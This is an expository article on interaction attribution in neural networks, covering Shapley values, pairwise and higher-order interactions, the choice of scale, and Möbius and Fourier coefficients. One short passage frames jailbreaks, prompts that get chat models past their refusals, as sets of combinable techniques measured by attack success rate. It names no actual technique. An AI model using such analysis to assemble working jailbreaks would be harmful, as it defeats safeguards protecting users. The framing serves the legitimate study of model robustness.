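# Interaction attribution in neural networks: measuring when features act together

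## Features, subsets and single-feature attribution

Interaction attribution is a family of methods that measure how far the joint effect of a group of features on a neural network's output differs from what their separate effects would predict. These methods grew out of single-feature attribution, which gives each feature its own score. The argument for them is that those scores are sometimes misleading.

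*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a sentiment classifier rates as positive. Hiding "never" turns the rating negative, because the remaining words form a complaint. Hiding "fails" also breaks the double negative. Methods that score one word at a time therefore credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, though neither word is positive by itself. The positive sentiment comes from the pair, which a list of single-word scores cannot show.

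Scoring each word in isolation does no better. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives the example "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "heartwarming" seems positive on its own, but "not" negates it here.

### Keeping some features and removing the rest

A feature is any part of an input, or of the network itself, that an experimenter can keep or remove. Removing it is ablation. The value function, written v(S), is the number that the experimenter reads off the model when only the features in the set S are kept. For the review there are six features, and v(S) might be the classifier's score for "positive" with some of the six words hidden. (Kang and colleagues use S for the hidden words, so their formulas need flipping before any comparison with most other work.)

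The individual effect of a feature is v(S with the feature) − v(S), the change in v when the feature joins a set S that does not yet contain it. This effect depends heavily on S, which is called the background. For example, adding "never" turns a complaint into praise when "fails" is in the background, but has nothing to reverse when "fails" is absent.

Features can be words, longer passages of text, training examples or internal components of the model. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that three research communities have been working on the same problem under different names: how a model's output depends on its input, its training data and its internal components. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) support this by running one algorithm on all three. In *ContextCite*,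 Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply the setup to the material a language model uses to answer a question, where a feature can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word.

| Features | What happens to the absent ones | What v(S) measures | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a film review | A placeholder replaces each one | The classifier's score for "positive" | Butler and colleagues |
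| Documents or sentences supplied with a question | The experimenter deletes their text | The probability of the original answer | Cohen-Wang and colleagues |
| Training images | The experimenter trains a new model without them | The lead of the right class over the best wrong class on one test image | Butler and colleagues |
| Attention heads | The experimenter sets their output to zero | Accuracy on multiple-choice history questions | Butler and colleagues |

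Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another, and a language model's designers build them in. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network used to find parts of the model that nobody designed. It takes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes on the way to its output, and rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called an SAE feature and tends to have a readable meaning. To ablate a feature, an experimenter subtracts its contribution from the activations.

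Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks combine several techniques, and each technique can serve as a feature. A natural choice for v(S) is then the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers when the prompt uses only the techniques in S.

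### What it means for a feature to be absent

The effect of removing a feature depends on how it is removed. Deleting "never" from a sentence can leave a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while masking it leaves a kind of gap that may have been rare in the network's training data. A numerical input such as a patient's age can't be left blank, so it has to be replaced with some value. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared 26 explanation methods and found that each could be characterised by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence.

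In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice behind Shapley-based scores. They distinguish two main ways to handle absent features. One replaces them with reference values, either fixed or drawn from data. The other averages the model's output over the cases consistent with the features still present. The two methods agree only when the features are statistically independent, and otherwise they can disagree about whether an interaction exists.

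Suppose, for example, that a model uses feature A and ignores feature B, but B always equals A in the data. For a given input, the model's output is 1, and the average output is 0. Replacing missing features with reference values gives v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 1, so B has no effect and there is no interaction. Averaging over consistent cases instead gives v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 1, because knowing B is as good as knowing A. v(AB) is now 1 less than v(A) + v(B), but this difference comes from the relationship between A and B in the data, since the model does not use B.

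### From a written answer to a number

For a classifier, v(S) is usually a logit, the raw score the network computes for a class before converting its scores into probabilities. A language model that writes a paragraph doesn't produce a single score like this, so the common solution is to generate an answer to the full prompt once, then compute the probability of that same answer after each ablation.

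The probability p of an answer is easy to compute because a language model works in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives p. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12, so long answers have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. Probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to fit. Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity, which is the average log-probability per token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.

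The scale used to measure a model's output can change the attribution result. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ranked prompt tokens by their importance to each generated token, measuring the output as a logit, a log-probability and a probability. Over 120 short questions, the rank correlations between the three lists ran from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. The test used one small model and one method based on derivatives, so the numbers may not carry over to ablation. Part of the disagreement should disappear under ablation, because probability and log-probability rise and fall together, so removing single features from the full prompt gives the same ranking on either scale. But the two rankings can differ again if a method averages over many backgrounds.

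Nguyen points out that re-scoring the original answer differs from letting the model write a new one. If a model first answered "Paris" and after an ablation would write "The capital is Paris", the probability of the original wording has dropped but the content has not changed. The original wording is a reasonable target for tracing a particular sentence to its source, but a poor one for studying jailbreaks, where it matters whether the model complies and not how it words the answer.

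### The Shapley value

Take two features, A and B, with v(none) = 0, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 4. How much of the 4 should we attribute to A?

A and B each add 1 against an empty background, for a sum of 2. Removing either one from the full pair subtracts 3, for a sum of 6. Neither sum equals the total of 4, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one background to the other.

Game theorists had met this problem as the division of a team's earnings among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restates a solution first published in 1953. The players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and each player's value is the expected rise in the total at the moment of that player's arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of the idea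 in machine learning and proposed it as a unified measure of feature importance, under the name SHAP. With n features, the value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the individual effect of i against the background S. The first is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

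A and B can be added in two orders. In either order, the first feature adds 1 and the second adds 3, so each feature's average is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The two scores sum to 4, which is the total that A and B add together.

Each feature was worth 1 on its own, and having both present added another 2 (measured against simple addition, one of several possible standards). Each score includes half of that 2, so the scores alone don't show how much came from the features acting together. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the general rule that the Shapley value divides equally among a group's members whatever the group creates beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups.

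So we can't infer from the Shapley values how the features interact. If the example instead had v(A) = v(B) = 2, there would be no surplus, since each feature would add 2 with or without the other. If it had v(A) = v(B) = 3, the features would overlap, and the second one added would contribute only 1. In both cases, as in the original example, v(AB) is 4 and the Shapley values are 2 and 2.

One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless. With one left glove and one right glove, each owner gets 50 cents, the same as if each glove were worth 50 cents on its own. If a third player joins with another left glove, the owner of the right glove gets about 67 cents and the two owners of left gloves get about 17 cents each. The left gloves are substitutes for each other and complements to the right one, but this can't be inferred from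 the three payments alone.

Lundberg and Lee have a strong argument for accepting this. They consider explanations that add up one term per feature, and show that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The scores must account for the model's full output on the input, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if a change to the model does not lower its contribution in any background. The theorem is sound, but it assumes an explanation with no term for a pair. Because the scores must account for the full output, the surplus has to be included in the scores of single features.

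Zhang and colleagues say that removing one feature at a time fails to capture synergy, and that the Shapley value addresses this problem by averaging over all subsets. The Shapley value does count the surplus from features acting together, but it doesn't show that there was a surplus. Showing that requires an index that scores groups of features as well as individual ones.

### When single scores are enough

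Scoring each feature separately is often adequate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an example in which Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a score per sentence described the model's behaviour well.

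*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the trolley problem with the moral ambiguity removed, so that "True" was plainly the right answer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered correctly 8% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but swapping in "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX, the group's method for finding interactions, identified a combination of four words, made up of two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the failure rate fell to nearly zero. The single-word scores were therefore a bad guide to what would fix the error. However, this is a single prompt, and the test doesn't show whether all four replacements were necessary, since changing only "pulling"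 and "lever" might have worked as well.

### The number of subsets

Each feature is either kept or removed, so n features have 2^n subsets. The six-word review has 64, and a computer could run the classifier on all of them in moments. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and a 300-word review has about 2 × 10^90, which is far too many to run. When the features are training examples, testing each subset requires training another model.

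Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that computing an exact Shapley value takes exponential time unless v has special structure that can be exploited, and that the standard practice is to estimate it from a sample of subsets. This is workable for single features, because 300 words need only 300 scores. The number of groups grows much faster, with 100 features forming 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, so even a perfect estimator would need a way to choose which groups to score. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at around 20 features, fewer than the words in many ordinary sentences. Handling more features depends on finding the few groups that matter without listing all the others.

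## When a joint effect exceeds its parts

The usual measure of the surplus that two features, A and B, create together is the pairwise interaction:

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

The interaction between A and B is their joint effect, v(AB) − v(none), minus their individual effects, v(A) − v(none) and v(B) − v(none). It also equals [v(AB) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(none)], which is how much the effect of A changes when B is present. Swapping A and B doesn't change the result, so the effect of B changes by the same amount when A is present. "None" means that A and B are both absent while the rest of the input stays fixed. Changing the rest of the input can change the interaction.

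The measure distinguishes the three earlier cases, which have identical Shapley values. The pair is worth 4 in all three. When each feature alone is worth 1, 2 or 3, the interaction is 2, 0 or −2, respectively.

A positive interaction is synergy, while a negative one can come from redundancy or suppression. Suppose that two documents state the same fact, and that each alone raises the score of the model's answer by 3. If both together also raise it by 3, the interaction is −3 because the documents are redundant. Now suppose that only one document states the fact, and the other is a retraction that has no effect by itself. If adding the retraction removes the increase of 3, the interaction is again −3, but this time because one document suppresses the effect of the other. Telling these cases apart requires the separate scores with neither document, each one alone, and both together. A redundant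 pair scores at least as high as its better member alone, whereas a suppressed pair scores lower.

*Genetic interaction networks* makes a similar distinction between buffering, where one mutation softens the effect of another, and suppression, where the double mutant is healthier than the sicker of the two single mutants. It treats synergy as a negative interaction because mutations usually lower the health that geneticists measure. The sign also reverses for features that lower v. If two features each lower the output by 3, and together also lower it by 3, the interaction is +3 although the features are redundant. It is therefore simplest to define v so that the features of interest raise it.

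### Four standards for "no interaction"

The formula assumes that the effects of non-interacting features add up. Other standards can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose a model completes a task in 2% of attempts with neither feature, 10% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 27% with both.

| Standard for "no interaction" | Predicted rate with both | Observed minus predicted | Question it suits |
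|---|---|---|---|
| The pair equals its better member | 20% | +7 points | Is it worth using both features? |
| The two succeed independently | 26.5% | +0.5 points | Do they work by separate routes? |
| The effects add | 28% | −1 point | How many extra successes does combining them bring? |
| The effects add in log-odds | 58% | −31 points | Do they supply separate evidence for one decision? |

If the effects add, the pair should reach 28%, which is the 2% that occurs without either plus 8 percentage points from A and 18 from B. The better-member rule predicts 20%, the result for B alone, because B does better alone than A.

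The independence standard comes from pharmacology, where it is called Bliss independence. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* describes the original example, in which an organism takes two poisons that perhaps attack different vital systems, and survives only if it survives both. The fraction that survives the combination is then the product of the fractions that survive each poison. Here A fails in 90% of attempts and B in 80%, so the joint failure rate would be 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% and the success rate 28%. But both rates already include the 2% baseline, so the product counts it twice. Dividing by 0.98 corrects this and gives a failure rate of 73.5% and a success rate of 26.5%.

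*What is synergy?* names Bliss independence as one of two main reference models for drug combinations. The other, Loewe additivity, compares doses. According to *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, the two are complementary because Bliss's model is for drugs that act on different targets and Loewe's is for drugs that share one. Loewe's model has no direct counterpart for features that an experimenter either keeps or removes, because such features have no dose.

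The log-odds standard works with odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The odds are 1/49 with neither feature, 1/9 with A and 1/4 with B. A multiplies the odds by about 5.4 and B by 12.25. Applying both multipliers to 1/49 gives odds of 1.36, or a success rate of about 58%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The observed odds with both features are 0.37, so the interaction is about −1.3 in natural logarithms.

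The first three rows of the table can all come from one model, with different amounts of overlap between the tasks that A and B solve. In this model, each attempt is a different task with a repeatable outcome, and the pair succeeds on exactly those tasks where A or B alone would succeed. No task needs the combination, so the joint rate depends only on the overlap. If B solves everything that A solves, the joint rate is 20%. If the overlap is what chance would produce, it is 26.5%. If A and B share only the 2% of tasks that need neither of them, it is 28%. Bliss allowed for such overlap in drugs. *Drug Combinations* gives the formula, which includes the correlation between susceptibility to one drug and to the other. Full correlation yields the better-member rule, and zero correlation yields independence.

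A joint rate of 27% therefore isn't enough to tell whether any task needed both features. It may be that none did, or that all of A's successes lie within B's and 7% of the tasks needed the pair. An experimenter can find out by comparing the results task by task. A joint rate above 28% would be enough to show that some tasks needed both features, provided that neither feature spoils tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

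If each condition had 100 separate attempts, sampling error would also be too large for any of the four comparisons to be clear evidence of an interaction. The 7-point gain over B alone would have a standard error of about 6 points. For the log-odds interaction of −1.3, it would be about 0.9, mostly because the 2% baseline would come from only two successes.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

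Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add up. The interaction in the example with v(none) = 0, v(A) = v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 4 is removable, because taking square roots leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and turns 4 into 2, the sum of the separate effects.

An interaction in measured responses may not reflect an interaction in the hidden process behind them. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978), by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus, describes a hypothetical experiment that tests memory after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. The chance of a correct response falls further in one condition, which suggests that people forget faster there. But that chance is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows the curve that links the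 two. Loftus drew four possible curves, all rising. With two of them, the quality of information showed the same interaction as the responses. With the third it showed no interaction, and with the fourth it showed the opposite one, meaning that people forgot more slowly in the condition where the chance of a correct response fell further.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) make the same point with a driving example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal when measured in speed but not in travel time, and both scales are valid.

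Some interactions remain under every such change. An increasing transformation can change the gaps between the four values but not their order. If adding A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, it will do so on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example. Among women with a body mass index below 25, those who had used a certain hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had never used it. Among women with an index of 30 or more, the ratio was 0.67. No increasing transformation of risk can give the therapy's effect the same direction in both groups.

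Such reversals are uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found only four that no rescaling could remove. They also showed a graph of a removable interaction to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised the problem. Removable interactions can still matter a great deal if people care about the scale on which they appear. Berrington de González and Cox point out that researchers would overlook important interactions if they counted only reversals.

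### Probability and log-odds can disagree about the sign

For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians often use logistic regression, which predicts log-odds as a sum of terms. A model of two features can include a term for their product, and the coefficient of that term is the interaction in log-odds. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, warned that this coefficient is not the interaction in probability and can have the opposite sign. A follow-up by Norton, Wang and Ai, *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, reports that none of 72 economics articles that used such terms between 1980 and 2000 interpreted the coefficient correctly.

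In the earlier example, the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. Adding the effects in probability predicts a joint rate of 28%, while adding them in log-odds predicts 58%. For any observed rate between the two, the interaction is therefore positive in probability and negative in log-odds. At 40%, for example, it is +12 percentage points in probability and about −0.7 in log-odds.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, explains the gap with the decision to buy a house. Suppose a buyer cares about how pleasant the house is and how good an investment it is, and neither affects how much the other matters. If the buyer already loves the house, a better investment value can hardly raise the chance of a purchase, because that chance is near 100%. Simonsohn calls this a mechanical interaction because it comes from the bounded probability scale. In a conceptual interaction,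 by contrast, one factor changes how much the other matters. Simonsohn recommends probabilities for practical questions about outcomes and the log-odds coefficient for questions about the underlying process.

That advice depends on log-odds being the right description of the process, which in psychology is usually a guess. Experimenters sometimes know more about a neural network. A classifier with two classes computes a logit for each, and the difference between them is exactly the log-odds of its answer, so the experimenter knows how the final scores become a probability. Measuring effects in log-odds therefore removes the distortion from that last step, though it doesn't prove that earlier layers combine evidence by addition.

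Averaging success rates over many tasks removes this advantage. Suppose the model always fails on half of the tasks. On the other half, it succeeds 4% of the time with neither feature, 20% with A, 40% with B and 80% with both. The effects of A and B add exactly in log-odds on these tasks, since the odds are 1/24, 1/4, 2/3 and 4. Over all tasks, the success rates are 2%, 10%, 20% and 40%, but adding the two effects in log-odds predicts 58% with both features. The pooled data therefore show a large negative interaction that is absent from every task on which the model can succeed. An experimenter can avoid this by calculating log-odds for each task before averaging.

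### Choosing a scale

The choice of scale often depends on the purpose of the study. Berrington de González and Cox discuss data on lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people exposed to both had 43.1 times the risk. Adding the effects predicts 30.9, and multiplying them predicts 221.3. The observed 43.1 is significantly below 221.3 but not significantly above 30.9. The original researchers wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. Addition is the right standard for that question because the additive scale reflects how many cancers quitting would prevent in each group. The data suggested that the numbers were similar, so a special programme seemed unnecessary. But the estimate for joint exposure was very uncertain, with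 a 95% interval from 20.1 to 88.6, so the true risk could still have been well above the additive prediction.

Multiplying risks is the same as adding log-probabilities, so an attribution method that scores log-probability uses the multiplicative standard. This applies to the average log-probability per token that Kang and colleagues use. In the example with rates of 2%, 10% and 20%, the multiplicative standard predicts 10% × 20% / 2% = 100% for the pair, and with slightly stronger features it would predict more than 100%. Predictions based on the log-odds score of Cohen-Wang and colleagues can't exceed 100%. For long answers the difference hardly matters, because log-odds and log-probability are almost equal when the answer's probability is tiny.

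Probabilities suit estimates of how often a system will fail, since they translate directly into numbers of failures. The better-member rule helps in deciding whether to combine two features or just use the stronger one, but beating it is weak evidence that they act together, because any two features that succeed on partly different tasks will beat it. Independence suits cases where either of two separate routes can produce the outcome. Log-odds suit cases where both features contribute to a single decision, especially when some rates are close to 0% or 100%.

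Genetics offers a further criterion for choosing a scale when there are many features. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* recommends a rule under which most pairs of mutations count as non-interacting, so an interaction is unexpected. In a network with thousands of features, a scale on which nearly every pair interacts would do little to help find the unusual ones. But this criterion picks the scale that gives the simplest description, which may differ from the scale that matters in practice. Publishing all four values for a pair, not only the interaction, lets readers apply whichever standard they need.

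### AND, OR and XOR

We can test what the definition captures with three simple logic rules. AND outputs 1 only when both features are present, OR when at least one is, and XOR (exclusive or) when exactly one is. The last two columns give the information-theoretic quantities explained in the next part, assuming the features are independent and each is present half the time.

| Rule | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction | Redundant information | Synergistic information |
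|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

AND is pure synergy because neither feature has an effect alone. OR is redundancy because either feature alone produces the full effect. XOR is suppression because each feature cancels the other's effect.

The better-member rule and the independence rule would both give AND a score of +1, OR 0 and XOR −1. OR scores 0 because the pair does as well as each member alone. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so calculating interactions on that scale requires giving these functions a small error rate. *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2023) calculates an interaction for noisy versions of the same functions, treating the output as a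 third variable. For these functions, that is equivalent to the pairwise interaction in log-odds. The interactions for AND and OR are equal in size and opposite in sign, and the one for XOR is negative and twice as large, which matches the ratios in the table.

Of the three, only XOR clearly remains an interaction under any change of scale, because the effect of A reverses when B is present. Wagenmakers and colleagues call interactions like AND and OR borderline. Under AND, A has exactly no effect without B, and no rescaling can turn that into an effect. But an experiment can't easily establish that an effect is exactly zero. Suppose that, without B, feature A raises the probability of an answer from one in a billion to one in a million. This multiplies the odds by a thousand, but the change is too small to see on a graph of probabilities, so the pair may look like a perfect AND.

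The sign also depends on what v measures. If v counts refusals instead of compliant answers, the 0s and 1s swap, and the interaction for AND changes from +1 to −1. Two features that are synergistic for compliance therefore have a negative interaction for refusal, though the model's behaviour is the same.

### Synergy in information theory

Information theory has a different definition of synergy. Its basic measure, mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to divide the information that two inputs provide about an output. Some of it is unique to one input, some is available from either (redundancy), and some is available only from both together (synergy). This approach is now called partial information decomposition, and researchers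 still disagree about exactly how to define its parts.

XOR is the standard example of synergy. Knowing that A is present doesn't help predict the output, because B may or may not be present to cancel it. The two inputs together determine the output, so the full 1 bit of information about it is synergistic. Measured by ablation, the same rule has an interaction of −2.

AND combines shared and synergistic information. The output is 1 in a quarter of cases, so the output's uncertainty is 0.811 bits, and each input alone provides 0.311 bits. According to *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015), under several definitions the inputs share those 0.311 bits, another 0.5 bits are synergistic, and neither input has unique information. Independent inputs can share information about the output because a 0 on either one is enough to show that the output is 0.

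AND and OR have the same information profile, but AND has an interaction of +1 and OR has an interaction of −1. Swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs and output of AND turns it into OR. This relabelling doesn't change how well an observer can predict one value from another, but it does change the interaction, which depends on whether a feature is present or absent and whether the output is high or low.

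An older measure, interaction information or co-information, summarises the relationship in one number. Williams and Beer showed that this number mixes redundancy with synergy, and *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) describes it as redundancy minus synergy. For AND and OR, Jansma's calculation gives −0.189, which is 0.311 − 0.5, and for XOR it gives −1. Averaging the pairwise interaction over many inputs has a similar weakness, because synergy on some inputs can offset redundancy on others.

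Information-theoretic synergy is useful for learning whether an observer needs both features to predict a model's output. It doesn't measure the direction of the effect, and it depends on how often each feature occurs. The pairwise interaction is the relevant measure of whether adding two features raises an output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and computing it requires only the four outputs.

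### Additive evidence and sudden outcomes

A model's behaviour can show a strong interaction between two features even when nothing inside the model responds specifically to the pair. Suppose that A and B each supply 0.6 units of evidence, that the evidence adds up, and that the model acts once the total reaches 1. The model then acts only when both features are present, so the outcome follows the AND rule with an interaction of +1. If the evidence stays the same but the threshold is 0.5, either feature is enough, and the outcome follows the OR rule with an interaction of −1.

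A gradual threshold behaves similarly. In this example, each feature adds 4 to the log-odds of some behaviour. If the log-odds start at −6, the probability is 0.2% with neither feature, 12% with one and 88% with both, so the interaction in probability is +64 points. If they start at −2, the probabilities are 12%, 88% and 99.8%, and the interaction is −64 points. The interaction in log-odds is zero in both cases.

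There is some evidence that language models behave in this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried two ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer yes-or-no questions in character as a certain persona, for instance a psychopathic one. They put example answers in the prompt, and they steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its activations. They then fitted the formula

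log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting log-odds. The constants a and γ set how much each intervention counts, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. No term combines m with N, so the two interventions simply add.

The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had not used to fit it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely answer, with a correlation of 0.97. Near that point, a small increase in the steering or the number of examples could change the model's behaviour abruptly.

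This is good support for addition in log-odds as an approximation, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a modest interaction. The formula describes averages over many questions, and it fails when the steering is too strong. In another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues could also read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model, which isn't possible in many experiments.

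Additive evidence is hard to recognise when an experimenter can only count successes. Suppose the log-odds of success start at −10 and each feature adds 5. With one feature, 0.7% of attempts succeed, so 100 attempts have about an even chance of producing no successes. With both features, half of attempts succeed. The counts would look like the result of a mechanism that requires both features, although each adds the same amount to the log-odds with or without the other.

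## How an interaction depends on what else is present

Suppose a model takes a majority vote of three features, A, B and C, so it outputs 1 when at least two are present and 0 otherwise. When C is absent, the output is 1 only if A and B are both present, so the pair follows the AND rule and has an interaction of +1. When C is present, either A or B is enough, so the pair follows the OR rule and has an interaction of −1. The average interaction over the two cases is 0.

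All three answers are correct, each for a different background. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) use the same example and work out the cases in between in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. If C is present with probability p, the expected interaction between A and B is 1 − 2p, which falls steadily from +1 to −1 as p rises from 0 to 1.

A pair of features has two possible backgrounds when there are three features in total and 262,144 when there are 20. The interaction can vary from one background to the next, so any single figure for it depends on which backgrounds the experimenter used and how much weight each one had.

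### Larger groups

The pairwise interaction is the change in A's effect when B joins. Repeating this step gives the interaction of three features, which is the change in the interaction between A and B when C joins. For the majority vote, it is −1 − 1 = −2. With no other features present, the full formula is

I(A, B, C) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none).

The general version is the discrete derivative. For a group S and a background T that contains none of its members, it is

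Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L),

where the sum runs over every subset L of S, from the empty set to S itself. Each term is the output when the background and some of the group's members are present. The term has a plus sign if the number of missing members is even and a minus sign if it is odd. For one feature the formula gives the individual effect, and for two it gives the pairwise interaction. A group of k features requires 2^k outputs for each background.

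*Faith-Shap* (2022) treats a positive derivative as a positive interaction effect. This is easy to interpret for pairs, but the sign can mislead for larger groups. Suppose three documents state the same fact, and any one of them is enough to raise v from 0 to 1. Each pair has an interaction of −1, as expected for redundant documents, but the interaction of all three is +1, even though the documents are completely redundant. The individual effects add up to 3 and the pairwise interactions add up to −3, so the three-way interaction must be +1 for the total to equal the documents' joint effect of 1.

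### The empty background

The Möbius coefficient of a group, m(S), is its interaction when every other feature is absent. Game theorists also call it the Harsanyi dividend. Setting T to the empty set in the discrete derivative gives

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum now runs over every subset T of S. In the majority vote, each single feature has a coefficient of 0, each pair has +1, and the group of three has −2.

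The model's output v(S) on any subset S is the sum of these coefficients m(T) over all subsets T of S. With all three features present, for example, the majority vote gives 3 × 1 − 2 = 1.

To prove this, we replace each m(T) in the sum with its definition. The output v(R) of any smaller set R then appears once for every set T that contains R and lies within S. If we choose a feature that is in S but not in R, these sets T form pairs that differ only in that feature. The two v(R) terms from each pair have opposite signs, so they cancel. Only v(S) is left, because it appears just once, with a plus sign.

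Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, calculated Möbius coefficients for the earlier example, "Her acting never fails to impress", using a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT. The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair together had a strongly positive one. All the coefficients added up to 0.98, the score of the full review. Hiding "never" removes the coefficient of every group that contains it, and the score fell to −0.96. The removed coefficients therefore add up to 1.94, which is the individual effect of "never" in the full sentence, but the word has a negative effect when all the other words are hidden.

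Möbius coefficients also determine the interaction against other backgrounds. Marichal and Mathonet show that if each feature outside S is present independently with probability p, the expected interaction of S is the sum of p^(|T| − |S|) × m(T) over all groups T that contain S. For A and B in the majority vote, this is 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 2p, as before. When p = 1, every other feature is present, and the interaction is the sum of the coefficients of all groups that contain the pair.

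### The average over all backgrounds

Another option, the Banzhaf interaction index, gives every background equal weight. It is named after John Banzhaf, who studied voting power in the 1960s. Marichal and Mathonet credit the game theorist Guillermo Owen with the idea of averaging the pairwise formula over backgrounds, and note that Murofushi and Soneda later rediscovered it.

The Banzhaf index is closely related to the Fourier coefficient, which comes from writing v as a sum of parity functions. The parity function of a group S equals +1 when an even number of its members are present and −1 when an odd number are present. With n features in total, the Fourier coefficient of S is

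F(S) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(T),

where the sum runs over all 2^n subsets T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of members of S that are present. For any group with at least one member, F(S) is half the difference between the average output when an even number of members are present and the average when an odd number are. Multiplying each F(S) by its parity function and adding the results gives back v.

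To connect the two quantities, consider the average of Δ_S v(T) over all 2^(n − |S|) backgrounds. Every subset of the n features consists of a background and some part of S, so each output appears exactly once in this average. Its sign is (−1)^|S| × (−1)^|S ∩ T|, where T now stands for the whole subset. Apart from the constant (−1)^|S|, this is the sign used in the Fourier coefficient. The Fourier coefficient divides by 2^n and the average divides by 2^(n − |S|), so

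Banzhaf interaction index of S = (−2)^|S| × F(S).

The average individual effect of a feature is therefore −2 times its Fourier coefficient. For a pair the factor is 4, and for a group of three it is −8.

The next table gives both sets of coefficients for AND and OR with two features and for the majority vote with three. The Fourier coefficients use the sign convention above, which counts the features that are present.

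| Group | AND, Möbius | AND, Fourier | OR, Möbius | OR, Fourier | Majority, Möbius | Majority, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each single feature | 0 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Each pair | 1 | 1/4 | −1 | −1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | – | – | – | – | −2 | 1/4 |

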